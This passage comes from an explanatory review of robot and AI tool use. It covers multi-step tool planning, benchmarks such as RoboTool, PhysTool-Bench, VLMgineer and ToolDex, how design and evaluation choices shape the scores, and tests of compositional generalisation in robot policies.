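| 1 | The hand is empty and moves to the short stick | Ends at 40 cm |
| 2 | The hand holds the short stick and takes its hook to the long stick's crosspiece | 40 to 65 cm |
| 3 | The short stick's hook pulls the long stick from 90 to 60 cm | 65 to 35 cm |
| 4 | The short stick lies on the table and the empty hand moves to the long stick | 35 to 60 cm |
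| 5 | The hand holds the long stick and takes its hook behind the ball | 60 to 65 cm |
| 6 | The long stick's hook pulls the ball from 115 to 75 cm | 65 to 25 cm |
| 7 | The long stick lies on the table and the empty hand moves to the ball | 25 to 75 cm |
| 8 | The hand holds the ball | 75 cm |

The first four modes do not bring the ball any closer. Modes 4 and 7 are easy to overlook because they begin with putting down a tool that was just useful. Maurya and colleagues built a simulated task around this step. The robot drags in a cube with a hook and must let go of the hook before it can lift the cube.

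The hand can reach at most 75 centimetres, which rules out the shorter plans. It would have to reach 115 centimetres to take the ball directly, 90 to take the long stick directly, and $115 - 25 = 90$ to hook the ball with the short stick.

The distances within a plan also depend on each other. Let $p$ be the position of the near end of the long stick at the end of mode 3. The hand has to grasp it there, so $p$ can be at most 75. At the end of the pull, the hand is at $p - 25$, which can't be less than 20, so $p$ must be at least 45. The table uses 60, but any value from 45 to 75 would satisfy these two limits.

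Toussaint and colleagues' solver makes checks like these first. It tests whether each important position is possible by itself, then whether all of them are possible together, before computing the movement between them, which takes roughly 10 seconds. Checking first saves a great deal of time, because with ten possible actions at every step there would be 100 million sequences of eight actions, and computing a full path for each would take more than 30 years. When a position is impossible, the solver also rules out the corresponding action in other sequences.

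### What the planner has to know in advance

Toussaint and colleagues tried the method on six problems, including one that required using a hook to get another hook. The solver found its first reasonable solutions in about 20 to 200 seconds. It also found some that its designers hadn't thought of, such as hitting a ball with the hook instead of pulling it in.

The solver finds the order of the actions, but people supply nearly everything else: an exact description of the objects' shapes and positions, a goal, a list of possible modes, and rules for when each can occur. In a 2019 extended abstract under the same title, the researchers report that replacing the list with a single general mode for contact worked in simple cases, but became slow much sooner than with the list as problems grew.

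The method also assumes that physics is perfectly predictable. It doesn't estimate how likely a plan is to go wrong, and it produces a fixed path with no way to react if the stick slips. The videos of its solutions show the computed paths, so they provide evidence about planning but little about whether a real arm would succeed.

### RoboTool

A language model can plan tool use without a handwritten list of what objects can do. *Creative Robot Tool Use with Large Language Models* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes RoboTool, a system that used GPT-4 to plan for a robot arm and a four-legged robot. RoboTool gave GPT-4 four separate jobs.

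1. The *Analyzer* looks for whatever makes the task difficult. In one task the robot has to cross between two sofas. From their positions and sizes, the Analyzer works out that the gap is 0.4 metres, while the robot can cross only 0.1.
2. The *Planner* decides which objects to use and in what order, for example by pushing a surfboard across the gap as a bridge.
3. The *Calculator* works out where each object has to go.
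4. The *Coder* turns the result into a Python program that calls the robot's built-in skills, such as walking, pushing or closing the gripper.

RoboTool's Planner and Calculator divide the problem much as Toussaint and colleagues did, first choosing a discrete order of actions and then working out the numbers. However, RoboTool has no optimiser to reject a plan that can't work.

Two of its six tasks test choosing a tool, two test using objects in sequence, and two test making a tool. The table gives the success rate over ten runs.

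| Task | RoboTool | Without the Analyzer | Without the Calculator | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing: pull in a milk carton with a hammer | 90% | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| Choosing: bridge the gap between sofas | 100% | 100% | 30% | 70% |
| Sequence: push a can onto paper with a stick, then pull the paper in | 70% | 40% | 10% | 70% |
| Sequence: use two boxes as steps onto a sofa | 100% | 70% | 0% | 80% |
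| Making: join magnetic blocks to press a button | 80% | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Making: set up a lever to lift a cube | 80% | 20% | 30% | 90% |
| Average | 87% | 42% | 25% | 77% |

The first three columns come from simulation, except for the two sofa tasks and the lever task. The four-legged robot did those, and people judged whether the plan in its generated program looked right. Xu and colleagues attribute the failures on real robots mainly to errors in perception and movement, such as the robot falling off a soft sofa.

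GPT-4 had a lot of help, because its input text gave each object's position, size and relevant physical properties, along with facts such as that the strip of paper couldn't be lifted. In the tests on real robots, an object detector located things for the arm, and the four-legged robot read printed markers attached to every object. It was still impressive in 2023 that a language model could turn such a description into a working plan, in one case with 15 steps. But the tests showed little about whether the system could have picked out the important facts for itself in an ordinary room.

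Later systems and tests have filled some of this gap. Deng and colleagues' GROW² works from an image instead of a written description. *HumanoidToolBench* (October 2026) has a humanoid robot choose among 55 objects, sometimes with a decoy present. It separately scores picking up a tool, using it while standing, and using it while moving. Both focus on using one tool per task. Research on tool making has developed separately. *VLMgineer* (2025), for instance, tests designs on 12 simulated tasks. Tests of longer tool sequences now mostly evaluate models that answer in words.

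### From recognising tools to ordering them

The largest such test is PhysTool-Bench, which *Beyond APIs* introduced in June 2026. It has 2,510 queries, each with an instruction and a picture of a place such as a workshop or kitchen. On average, a picture contains 8.6 tools, and the job requires 3.1 of them. The model has to name the required tools in order of use.

Each required tool has a step number. Tools with the same number can come in either order. If the step numbers of the tools in the model's answer are $s_1, s_2, \ldots, s_M$, the order is correct when

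$$s_1 \le s_2 \le \cdots \le s_M.$$

An *exact match* also requires that no tool is missing and no extra one appears.

One query asks for the tools to make a picture frame. The expected order is tape measure, square, saw, glue, clamp, nail gun, sandpaper, numbered 1 to 7. A model listed all seven but put the sandpaper before the glue, which gives 1, 2, 3, 7, 4, 5, 6. The drop from 7 to 4 makes the whole answer count as wrong. Many woodworkers sand the pieces before gluing them, so the scoring can reject an order that works in practice.

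Gemini-3.1-Pro had the most exact matches of the 13 models tested, with 21.0%. It scored 58.7% for naming the tools in the picture, on a measure that penalises both missed and invented tools. GPT-5.2 scored 60.3% for naming tools but had 10.7% exact matches, and GPT-4o scored 58.5% but had 5.6%.

Much of this fall comes from the scoring. Naming tools earns partial credit, but a plan earns credit only if it matches exactly. When the researchers gave partial credit and ignored the order, Gemini's plans scored 67.3%, higher than its score for naming everything in view. A member of the research team who answered 100 of the queries had a similar fall, from 80.6% with partial credit to 38% for exact matches. In fields this person knew very well, exact matches rose to 75%.

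The most common failure was replacing a required tool with an unsuitable one, rather than getting the order wrong. In a sample of Gemini's failures, 41% of the tools missing from its plans were ones it had correctly named when it only had to list what was there.

Gemini's lead is hard to interpret because Gemini-3.1-Pro also produced the final lists of required tools and their order. Some of its answers may match those lists exactly because both reflect the same model's approach to a job.

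PhysTool-Bench also tests a different kind of planning from the crow experiments. Its tools are all available from the start, and measuring before sawing is common advice that a model could recall from text. None of the queries quoted in the paper requires a model to notice that one stick is 15 centimetres too short and that another can be used to fetch a longer one.

### How errors compound

If each step of a plan succeeds with probability $p$, and the steps are independent, the chance of completing all $n$ steps is

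$$P = p^n.$$

| Success per step | 2 steps | 8 steps | 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 92% | 86% |
| 95% | 90% | 66% | 46% |
| 90% | 81% | 43% | 21% |
| 80% | 64% | 17% | 4% |

A robot that succeeded at each of the eight modes in the two-stick plan 90% of the time would get the ball less than half the time. Getting the ball 90% of the time would require a success rate of about 98.7% per mode. RoboTool's modest 70% success rate on the task with the can and the paper would require about 97.7% per step if every run took 15 steps.

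Compounding errors explain part of why Gemini matched fewer of the longer plans in PhysTool-Bench. It matched 34.5% of plans with two tools, which corresponds to about 59% per tool, since $0.587^2 \approx 0.345$. At that rate it should match about 4% of plans with six tools and about 1.4% of plans with eight, but it matched only 0.5% of plans with six or more. The model named a correct first tool 54% to 57% of the time whatever the length of the plan, so longer jobs seem to make the later choices harder, or to leave more room for disagreement about the right plan.

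The formula underestimates how often a robot succeeds if it can notice a failure and try again. With one retry, a step that works 80% of the time succeeds with probability $1 - 0.2^2 = 96\%$, and a plan of eight such steps succeeds 72% of the time instead of 17%. Retrying helps this much only if the first failure does no damage. In Wimpenny and colleagues' experiments, some crows pushed the sticks further into the tubes while trying to get them out, until the researchers fitted blocks behind the sticks.

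Changing the plan can work better than repeating a step. Twice, when a crow called Pierre couldn't extract a stick in the three-tool task, he left the room and came back with a longer twig of his own. With the twig he needed only two tools, and he got the food.

### Telling a bad plan from a bad movement

A robot that fails to get the ball may have had the wrong plan, or it may have dropped the stick. The success rate alone doesn't show which happened. One remedy is to record what the agent tries first, as Taylor and colleagues did with seven crows. Four of the crows solved the problem on the first trial, but six used the short stick correctly the first time they used it.

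Another is to supply the correct plan and see how much the success rate improves. Let $Q$ be the probability that the agent's own plan is correct and $E$ the probability that it carries out a correct plan successfully. If wrong plans always fail, its overall success rate is

$$S = Q \times E.$$

Suppose a robot succeeds 30% of the time by itself and 60% of the time when a person supplies the plan. Then $E$ is 0.6 and $Q$ is $0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5$. The robot plans correctly about half the time, and better planning alone could not raise its success rate above 60%. If the supplied plan made no difference, all the failures would come from movement. The calculation assumes that the agent can follow the supplied plan as well as one of its own, which may not be true of a policy never trained on step-by-step instructions.

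Physical Intelligence's air-fryer demonstration was an informal version of this test. Step-by-step guidance helped the robot a good deal, so at least some of the difficulty was working out the steps.

Experimenters can also supply only part of the plan. In Deng and colleagues' simulated tests, one of the methods given the correct tool succeeded 85% of the time at sweeping but never at lifting, so its failures at lifting can't have come from choosing the wrong tool. In Maurya and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 usually described a correct plan itself but never completed the tool task.

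Neither method detects a correct plan that is only a habit. Detecting one requires changing the task so that the usual first step becomes unnecessary. Xu and colleagues did this by narrowing the gap between the sofas until the robot could walk across. The full RoboTool system then tended to leave the surfboard alone, but without the Analyzer it tended to use a tool anyway, like the crows that pushed the long stick into an unneeded box. In the two-stick example, an experimenter could move the ball to 95 centimetres in some trials, within reach of the short stick, and to 70 in others, within reach of the hand. A policy that still fetched both sticks would get the ball every time, so its success rate would not reveal that it wasn't planning.

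## Designing a tool for the task

In the two-stick problem, the robot only had to fetch the longer stick. If neither stick could reach the ball, the robot would have to make one that could. RoboTool's tool-making tasks came close to this, but the robot assembled parts that somebody had provided.

Children can use a hook well before they can invent one. In *Making Tools Isn't Child's Play* (2011), Sarah Beck and colleagues asked children to lift a small bucket out of a tube. Children aged four to seven chose a ready-made hook, but children aged three to five consistently failed to make one from a pipe cleaner. Even the youngest could make one after a demonstration, so their difficulty was in thinking of the shape, not in bending it.

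### Why shape and motion have to be searched together

A shape is only as good as the motion that goes with it. Let $R(g, m)$ be the reward for using a tool of shape $g$ with motion $m$. The designer wants the best pair:

$$(g^*, m^*) = \arg\max_{g,\,m} R(g, m).$$

The value of a shape $g$ by itself is $\max_m R(g, m)$, its reward with the best possible motion $m$. A designer can try only some motions, so a low score may mean that the shape is bad or that the right motion wasn't tried.

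Improving the shape and the motion separately can also fail. Suppose the task is to bring a cube closer, and the rewards are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Sweep from the side | Pull straight back |
|---|---|---|
| Straight stick | 0.4 | 0 |
| Hook | 0.1 | 1 |

A designer who starts with the straight stick and the sweep gets a reward of 0.4. Changing only the stick lowers the reward to 0.1, and changing only the motion lowers it to 0. The designer can reach the best pair only by changing both at once.

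Designing a tool also makes the search much larger. If a tool consists of rectangular blocks, each block takes nine numbers to describe: three for its size, three for its position and three for its orientation. Each point on the arm's path takes six. A three-block tool with a five-point path therefore has 57 numbers to set, compared with 30 for the same path when the tool is given.

Design makes a task easier in one respect, though, because a robot that can design its tools may succeed with fairly crude control. A cube tends to slip sideways off a plain stick, so the arm has to move precisely, but a tool with walls around the cube works with many different pulls.

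### VLMgineer

Earlier systems usually started from a template, such as a stick with an adjustable length and angle, and searched for the best settings. *VLMgineer* (July 2025) describes a system from the University of Pennsylvania in which a vision-language model writes the whole design.

1. The model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives the code that defines a simulated scene, a picture of the scene and a description of the task. Usually 20 copies of it work in parallel without access to each other's answers, which makes the designs more varied.
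2. Each copy proposes ten tools and ten motions for each tool, so a round produces $20 \times 10 \times 10 = 2{,}000$ pairs. A tool is a set of connected rectangular blocks, attached either to the end of the arm or to the gripper's two fingers. A motion is a list of positions and orientations for the end of the arm, plus commands to open or close the gripper if the tool uses it.
3. A physics simulator runs every pair, and a formula written for the task gives each a reward between 0 and 1.
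4. The system keeps the five best pairs, minus any that fall below a minimum reward for the task.
5. The model receives these pairs and designs new tools from them. It either changes one block of an existing tool (*mutation*) or combines blocks from two tools (*crossover*), and it writes new motions to go with the result. The simulator then scores the new pairs.

Most tasks get three rounds, or 6,000 pairs, which take about half an hour. The final answer is the best pair from any round. The search changes only the examples in the model's input, not the model.

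The robot never has to pick up its tool. The blocks weigh a few grams at most, whatever their size, so the simulation can't show whether a design would be too heavy. The arm's motion is fixed in advance, so the arm can't adjust if an object rolls away.

RoboToolBench, the accompanying set of tests, has 12 tasks that are hard or impossible to do with the bare gripper. They include fetching a cube that is out of reach, taking a cookie from a jar, pulling the middle book out of a row of five without disturbing the others, and moving turkey legs from a pot to a box. In another, inspired by the tool use of New Caledonian crows, the robot has to get a cube out of a transparent pipe with two exits. The rewards give partial credit.

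### One task in full: gathering spheres

In the task called GatherSpheres, small balls lie in an open container with three walls, and the robot has to lift as many as possible above 30 centimetres. The reward is the average height gained by the balls, up to a cap. For $n$ balls, with $h_i$ the height gained by ball $i$ and $H$ the cap, this can be written as

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\min(h_i, H)}{H}.$$

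Suppose there are 20 balls and the system tries two designs in the first round. A flat plate lifts five balls to the cap while the rest roll off, so its reward is $5/20 = 0.25$. A scoop picks up all 20, but seven bounce out and fall back to where they started, so its reward is $13/20 = 0.65$. The minimum reward for this task is 0.6, so the system discards the plate and keeps the scoop.

In the second round, the model adds guards to the sides of the scoop. If 18 balls now stay in, the reward is 0.9. The guards also widen the scoop, so it might hit the container's walls if it repeats the old motion. This is one reason to write new motions for every altered tool. In the third round, a bar across the top might keep in the last two balls.

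The numbers in this example are invented, except for the minimum, but the design changes resemble those in the experiment. An early scoop was open at the top, and balls bounced out of it. Later designs added guardrails, and one had protected sides and strips overhead.

Penn Today's *Helping robotic arms solve problems using tools* (June 2026) reports that some of the system's designs can be 3D-printed and tested in the real world. A summary of the ICLR 2026 conference version of *VLMgineer* lists real-robot rewards of 0.71 for gathering spheres, 0.76 for lifting a plate and 0.96 for moving a ball across a table.

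### People's designs and ready-made tools

For comparison, three students had five minutes per task to write a description of a tool and how to use it. One did research on robot learning, another did research on language models, and the third had no relevant research experience. Gemini then turned each description into five tools with ten motions each, and the simulator scored the 50 pairs of tool and motion. VLMgineer's average reward was higher on every task, by an average of 64.7%.

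The researchers also tried the original tools from four tasks in RLBench, an older library of simulated robot tasks. These included a stick, a hockey stick and a spatula, and the model again proposed 50 motions. VLMgineer improved on the original tools by an average of 24.3%, though on two of the four tasks the original tool did about as well in its best run.

Both percentages describe gains in reward, not how often the robot completed the task, and both come from very unequal numbers of trials. If one pair in a thousand solved a task, the chance of finding a solution would be

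$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 5\% \qquad\text{with 50 trials, and}\qquad 1 - 0.999^{6000} \approx 99.8\% \qquad\text{with 6,000.}$$

A large advantage could therefore appear even if the designs were no better on average. The students also had no chance to revise, and anyone who watched balls bounce out of a scoop would probably think of adding a guard. The experiment shows that thousands of trials with feedback beat a single written description. That is useful to someone who wants a tool in half an hour, but it is weak evidence that the model is a better designer than the students.

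The RLBench tools were at a further disadvantage because they came from similar but different tasks. VLMgineer's developers acknowledge that these tools reflect what people commonly use and weren't necessarily designed to make the task as easy as possible.

### RobotSmith: dough and water

*RobotSmith* (June 2025) leaves more of the detail to numerical optimisation. Several agents based on vision-language models collaborate to propose, criticise and revise a design. The system then produces a path for the robot arm, and finally an optimiser adjusts the tool's geometry and its use together. For example, the agents might choose a bowl with a handle, and the optimiser would then set how deep the bowl is and how far the arm tilts it.

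Four of its nine tasks involve rigid objects, such as holding a phone upright and reaching a distant cube. Three involve dough, which the robot has to flatten, cut in half or form into the shape of a calabash, a gourd with a narrow waist. The other two involve carrying water and pouring it into a bottle. Dough and water make demands on a tool's shape that rigid objects don't. A cage of separate bars can drag a cube but can't hold water, and dough keeps the mark of a badly aimed press.

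RobotSmith succeeded 50.0% of the time on average, compared with 21.4% for using a 3D model generator to make the tool and 11.1% for retrieving an existing tool. The developers also used some of the designs on a real robot, for tasks including shaping dough and filling a bottle.

A success rate can look very different from a best score. If a system has eight runs at a task and each succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that its best run is a success is $1 - (1-p)^8$. Applying this to the three averages gives:

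| Method | Average success rate | Chance of at least one success in eight runs |
|---|---|---|
| RobotSmith | 50.0% | 99.6% |
| 3D generation | 21.4% | 85% |
| Tool retrieval | 11.1% | 61% |

If each method were judged by its best run, RobotSmith would look almost perfect and the weakest method would look respectable. The calculation treats all tasks as equally hard, which they aren't. A system that always solved half of its tasks and never solved the rest would also average 50%, but extra runs wouldn't help it. A large gap between the best score and the success rate therefore suggests that a system can solve most of the tasks, but not reliably, perhaps because the models propose a different design each time. Partial credit also widens the gap, since a run that delivers 80% of the water can earn a high score and still count as a failure.

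Whether the best or the average result matters more depends on how the system is used. A workshop can run it eight times, test all the tools and keep the best, while a robot that needs a tool immediately has to use whichever one it gets. VLMgineer's developers report rewards averaged over five runs, but these already include a selection like the workshop's, because each run's result is the best of thousands of simulated trials.

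### Separating the model from the trials

A good final tool could come from a model that knows what shape the job needs, or from a simulator that rejects thousands of bad ideas. (A long search may also find designs that work only because of errors in the simulated physics.)

The summary of the later version of *VLMgineer* reports that, with 8,000 trials each, the full system earned an average reward of 0.94, compared with 0.43 when the model never built on its earlier proposals. More than half of the final reward therefore depended on feeding back the results. This is a better test than the one in the original version, where the system without evolution stopped after its first proposals and so had fewer trials. The form of the feedback seems to have mattered less. In a separate comparison, adding a picture of how each attempt ended lowered the reward slightly, from 0.55 to 0.52, although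 one might expect a designer with a good grasp of physics to benefit from seeing where the balls had gone.

Changing the model, however, made a large difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.61, OpenAI's o3 0.38, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.34 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 0.07. If the results depended almost entirely on the simulator, the weaker models should have scored much closer to the strongest. But some of the difference may come from skill at writing valid code and calculating coordinates, which a model needs before its choice of shape can matter.

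A study of programs written by language models shows why equal budgets matter. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, gave an elaborate evolutionary system and two simple methods $20 each for nine mathematical problems. One of the simple methods showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully, without favouring the best. It matched or beat the elaborate system on six of the problems. On one problem, experts' better formulation improved the result more than any search method had.

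People also set up much of the problem in VLMgineer. They chose the blocks, the attachment to the arm and the reward for each task, and they told the model in its instructions that it does better with complex, intricate tools. They also set the number of trials per task, from 375 for the cookie jar to 20,250 for lifting a box.

The simple methods that Gideoni and colleagues tested still draw every proposal from a language model, so comparing against them can't show how much the model contributes to the design of a tool's shape. A comparison with random shapes could show this. A program would join blocks at random, then make random changes to the best shapes after each round, with the same 6,000 trials in total. The model would still propose ten motions for each shape, because random motions would mostly miss the target and make any shape look useless. If the random shapes ended up nearly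 as good as the model's, the tool's success would be due mainly to the trials. If they did much worse, the model's choice of shapes would have made the difference.

*VLMgineer* doesn't include this test. Neither does RobotSmith's main comparison, because its two competitors, a 3D generator and a collection of existing tools, both start from sensible shapes. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a weak designer, earned a reward of 0.07 even after many trials, which hints that random shapes would also do badly. But a model that often writes faulty code could do worse than chance, so its score can't replace the missing test.

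## Testing whether policies recombine tools, actions and targets

A trained policy raises much the same doubt as a designed tool. When a robot scoops nuts with a ladle, its policy may have learned things about ladles, scooping and nuts that would help in other jobs, or it may have learned only this job. Success doesn't show which, so researchers test the policy on a combination of tool, action and target that wasn't in its training.

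The argument behind such a test has three premises.

1. A tool task splits into a tool, an action and a target.
2. What a policy learns about one of these elements in one combination also applies in others.
3. A policy that has learned the elements separately will therefore succeed at a new combination, while a policy that has memorised whole combinations will fail.

If all three are true, success on new combinations is good evidence of compositional generalisation. The trap-tube transfer sets changed the appearance or position of objects, whereas this test keeps the elements from training and changes only how they are combined.

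### Sixty combinations from twelve elements

Suppose a robot has four tools (a spoon, a spatula, a ruler and a cup), three actions (push, press and lift) and five targets (dough, sand, nuts, a banana and a sponge). That makes $4 \times 3 \times 5 = 60$ combinations but only $4 + 3 + 5 = 12$ elements. A fifth tool would add one element and 15 combinations, so a robot that needs demonstrations of every combination would need demonstrations of 15 more.

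To test recombination, the experimenter has to leave some combinations out of training while keeping every tool, action and target in it. Five combinations are enough to include all 12 elements, but each target would then appear with only one tool and one action, so a policy could learn to push with the spoon whenever it sees dough, without using the instruction. The 20 combinations below make a better training set. Each cell gives the action that the robot practises with that tool and target.

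| | Dough | Sand | Nuts | Banana | Sponge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon | Push | Press | Lift | Push | Press |
| Spatula | Press | Lift | Push | Press | Lift |
| Ruler | Lift | Push | Press | Lift | Push |
| Cup | Push | Press | Lift | Push | Press |

Every row and every column contains all three actions, so training includes every possible pair of elements. In the other 40 combinations, only the grouping of all three elements is new. For example, the robot has never lifted sand with the spoon, but it has lifted nuts with the spoon, lifted sand with the spatula and pressed sand with the spoon.

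The pairs covered in training seem to matter. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) compared 55 selections of training tasks in which a robot picks up an object, places it and presses a button. Policies succeeded more often on unseen combinations when training had covered more of the pairs within those combinations.

The same work includes a test with human demonstrations, three objects, three containers and three places to take the container. The policy trained on nine of the 27 combinations, chosen to be balanced in much the same way as the table above. It succeeded 11.67% of the time on those nine and 12.96% on the other 18. The policy did no worse on new combinations, but it failed so often on the ones it had practised that most of its failures must have had a cause other than the combination being new. Scores this low also leave little room for a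 loss to show up.

### When a new combination is simply harder

In the example, the policy is trained to lift dough and bananas with a ruler, and sand with a spatula. Even if it learned these tasks perfectly, it would have trouble lifting sand with the ruler, because sand runs off a ruler. The contact between tool and target has properties that neither has alone, so a policy may fail for reasons unrelated to recombination.

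One control is to compare each combination with itself. If the experimenter changes every "push" in the table to "press", every "press" to "lift" and every "lift" to "push", the result is a second training set with the same balance. Doing it again gives a third. Each of the 60 combinations belongs to exactly one of the three sets, so if one policy trains on each set, every combination $c$ gets a score from a policy that practised it and scores from two that didn't. The share of the success rate that survives is

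$$R(c) = \frac{S_{\text{new}}(c)}{S_{\text{trained}}(c)}.$$

In an invented example, lifting sand with the ruler succeeds 5% of the time after practice and 4% without it, while pushing dough with the spatula succeeds 80% of the time after practice and 20% without it. Pushing dough has the higher success rate without practice, but it is the only one that shows a clear failure to recombine, because that rate is just a quarter of its rate after practice, compared with four fifths for lifting sand.

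Training three policies takes a lot of work, and an easier control is to drop combinations that are impossible or unusually hard. Yang, Na and colleagues (2026) did this in *Same Scene, Different Task* before testing any models. They crossed three objects with five destinations from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. Nine of the 15 pairs were missing from the demonstrations, and they kept five of those nine. One of the pairs they dropped would have required putting a bowl into itself.

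### When copying is good enough

Lifting sand with the spoon has the opposite problem, because a policy that had memorised lifting nuts with the spoon could pass. The two tasks look much alike, and nearly the same movement works for both.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) deliberately included a case like this in *Correcting Where, Preserving How*. One of their 16 altered LIBERO tasks changes only the color of a bowl, from the familiar black to white. The policy π0, an earlier relative of π0.5, succeeded in 68 of 800 attempts across the 16 tasks, and 47 of those successes came from the white-bowl task. The average success rate over all 16 tasks would therefore overstate π0's flexibility, since it is about three times the rate on the other 15.

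The best control is a task in which copying the nearest trained behaviour fails. *MESA* (2026), a set of robot tests, trains policies to put a cup in the right side of a dish drainer and then tests them on the left side. Eight of its 20 new tasks also have an unfamiliar structure. For instance, the robot opens things or closes them in training, but in the test it has to open something, put an object inside and close it again.

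The experimenter can also keep all the objects in view in every episode. If sand and nuts are always both on the table, the policy cannot infer the job from the scene, and one that ignores the instruction will often lift the wrong material. Recording what the policy did when it failed helps distinguish two kinds of failure, completing a familiar job instead of the requested one and dropping the spoon.

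### Recognising a new combination

Researchers have already tested recombination with real tools, but the task was to recognise actions in video. *TACO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents about 2,500 recordings of people using a tool in one hand on a target held or steadied by the other. The recordings cover 131 combinations of tool, action and target, with 15 different actions. A program had to name the action from first-person video.

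The dataset has four test sets, which distinguish between new shapes of familiar tools, new combinations, and new kinds of tools. The table gives the accuracy of two programs, AIM and CACNF. AIM adapts a general image model, while CACNF also uses boxes marking the hands and objects.

| What is new in the test | AIM | CACNF |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the tool's shape nor the combination | 83.1% | 86.2% |
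| The tool's shape | 82.8% | 77.3% |
| The combination | 53.7% | 63.0% |
| The kind of tool | 39.3% | 44.0% |

Both programs scored more than 20 points lower on new combinations, a far larger drop than on new shapes. One likely reason is that the tool and target together usually indicate the action, so the programs could learn to name it from the objects without relying much on the movement. CACNF's boxes carry less information about the objects' appearance, and its score fell less on new combinations.

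Recognising a new combination is much easier than performing it, because the program doesn't have to produce the movement or deal with contact. The drop was large even for recognition, which is a bad sign for the second premise.

### What ToolDex contains

*TOOLDEX*, from November 2026, is bigger than TACO and closer to robot control. Elmoghany and colleagues recorded 10,853 trials of 60 combinations, using 45 tools and 16 actions. The targets include rigid objects such as boxes, loose materials such as nuts and sand, and soft ones such as dough. Eight fixed cameras and a headset filmed each trial, which lasted 19 seconds on average. The researchers spent an hour on each combination, moving the objects around and leaving four or five irrelevant tools on the table.

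For many combinations, the researchers started with an ordinary job and its usual tool, then chose substitutes a person might use instead. The records include the tool's position and orientation throughout, so a robot with a different hand can try to reproduce the tool's movement.

Elmoghany and colleagues also define tests that hold out single elements and tests that hold out combinations. These are the right tests for the argument above, but the paper includes no results for either kind, in the main text or the appendix.

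Anyone who holds out combinations will have to choose them carefully, because leaving out a tool's only combination removes that tool from training. If the 45 tools were all distinct, at least 30 of them would appear in only one of the 60 combinations. The reported averages suggest the problem is smaller. Each action involves 3.6 tools on average, or about 58 tool-action pairs in total, and each tool takes part in an average of 2.3 actions. Those figures fit about 25 kinds of tool, so the 45 probably include several versions of some kinds, such as spoons of different shapes.

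### What ToolDex has measured so far

The published tests measure other abilities, including tool choice. The best vision-language models scored 80% on tool choice, and the weakest, Qwen-3.5-9B, scored 55.7%. The scoring accepts any match in a model's list of suggestions, but it can also be too strict. Several models suggested crushing nuts with a rolling pin, which would work but gets no credit if the person used a pestle.

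The models were much worse at showing how to move the tool. When they were asked to draw the tool's path on the image, Gemini Robotics-ER came closest to the recorded path, but was off by an average of 230 pixels. The cameras record images 1,280 pixels wide.

For the robot tests, Elmoghany and colleagues turned the human recordings into movements for simulated robot hands and compared four methods on six tasks. *Replay* repeats the converted movement, *Imitation* trains a policy on it, and ManipTrans and Dex-X use reinforcement learning to follow the recording while adjusting to contact.

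| Task | Replay | Imitation | ManipTrans | Dex-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stir coffee with a spatula | 7.0% | 1.6% | 52.2% | 72.7% |
| Scoop nuts with a ladle | 22.2% | 9.1% | 62.9% | 66.8% |
| Scoop nuts with a scooper | 31.0% | 9.8% | 45.3% | 31.3% |
| Crush a banana with a mallet | 10.2% | 2.6% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| Crush nuts with a pestle | 7.0% | 1.9% | 16.8% | 46.7% |
| Collect sand with a squeegee | 6.9% | 2.6% | 12.6% | 57.5% |
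| Average | 14.0% | 4.6% | 40.5% | 55.1% |

The two scooping tasks are the most useful comparison here because they differ only in the tool. Dex-X succeeded more than twice as often with the ladle as with the scooper, and ManipTrans also did better with the ladle, but simple replay did better with the scooper. Which tool is harder therefore depends on the method, so an experimenter can't use one method's scores to correct for the difficulty that another method faces. If Dex-X scored 30% on scooping nuts with a scooper it had never used for nuts, it would be doing about as well as it does with practice.

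The scooping results also cast some doubt on the first premise. "Scoop" is one entry in the list of actions, but a ladle and a scooper need different hand movements. A policy may have no internal representation of scooping in general.

ManipTrans and Dex-X control different hands in different simulators, so the 15-point difference in their averages doesn't show which method is better. Success in these tests means following the recording to its end without straying too far or losing stability, and some episodes begin partway through the recording. ManipTrans also trains a separate policy for every task. A policy that has learned only to crush nuts with a pestle has no other tools, actions or targets to recombine, so its score isn't evidence of whether policies can recombine them.

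### Known skills in new combinations

Researchers have tested recombination directly in vision-language-action models, mostly with simpler tasks. Yang and colleagues tested four models that other teams had trained on LIBERO. On six familiar tasks, such as putting a wine bottle on a rack, the models averaged between 89% and 97% success. On five new pairings of the same objects and destinations, π0.5 averaged 51% and the other three averaged between 2% and 20%.

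The pairings were physically possible. π0-FAST, another relative of π0.5, put the cream cheese on the plate 88% of the time, while π0.5 did so only 25% of the time. With the wine bottle and the stove, π0-FAST succeeded 1% of the time and π0.5 succeeded 77% of the time.

When π0.5 failed, it had usually completed a familiar task instead, most often one involving the right object. Told to put the wine bottle on the stove, it put the bottle on the rack. When the researchers gave it no instruction, it turned on the stove in one trial and put the bowl on the plate in another. They call this a *vision shortcut*, meaning that the policy selects its actions from the scene because the scene was usually enough to identify the task in training.

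Policies can learn a similar shortcut between objects and places. In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026), each object appeared in three of the table's five regions during training, and every region held an object in some examples. SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, picked up the requested object 44% of the time in familiar pairings and never in new ones. With the new pairings, it also no longer reached reliably for the right object.

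Zhang and colleagues looked for the point at which such attempts go wrong. Much as a success rate can be split into planning and execution, they write the chance of completing a stage of a task as

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{reaches the right object}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{reaches it}).$$

To separate π0.5's ability to grasp from its ability to reach the right place, researchers moved the robot's hand to a good starting position beside the right object and then let the policy act without further help. On eight altered tasks, this raised the rate of successful grasps from 64.5% to 95.8% and the rate of completed tasks from 34% to 66.5%. The policy could still use much of what it had learned about grasping, but without help it often moved the hand to the wrong place.

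In one task in an unfamiliar kitchen, the robot's grasp rate for a can of soup rose from 0% to 100%, but it never got the can into the basket.

### Three remedies

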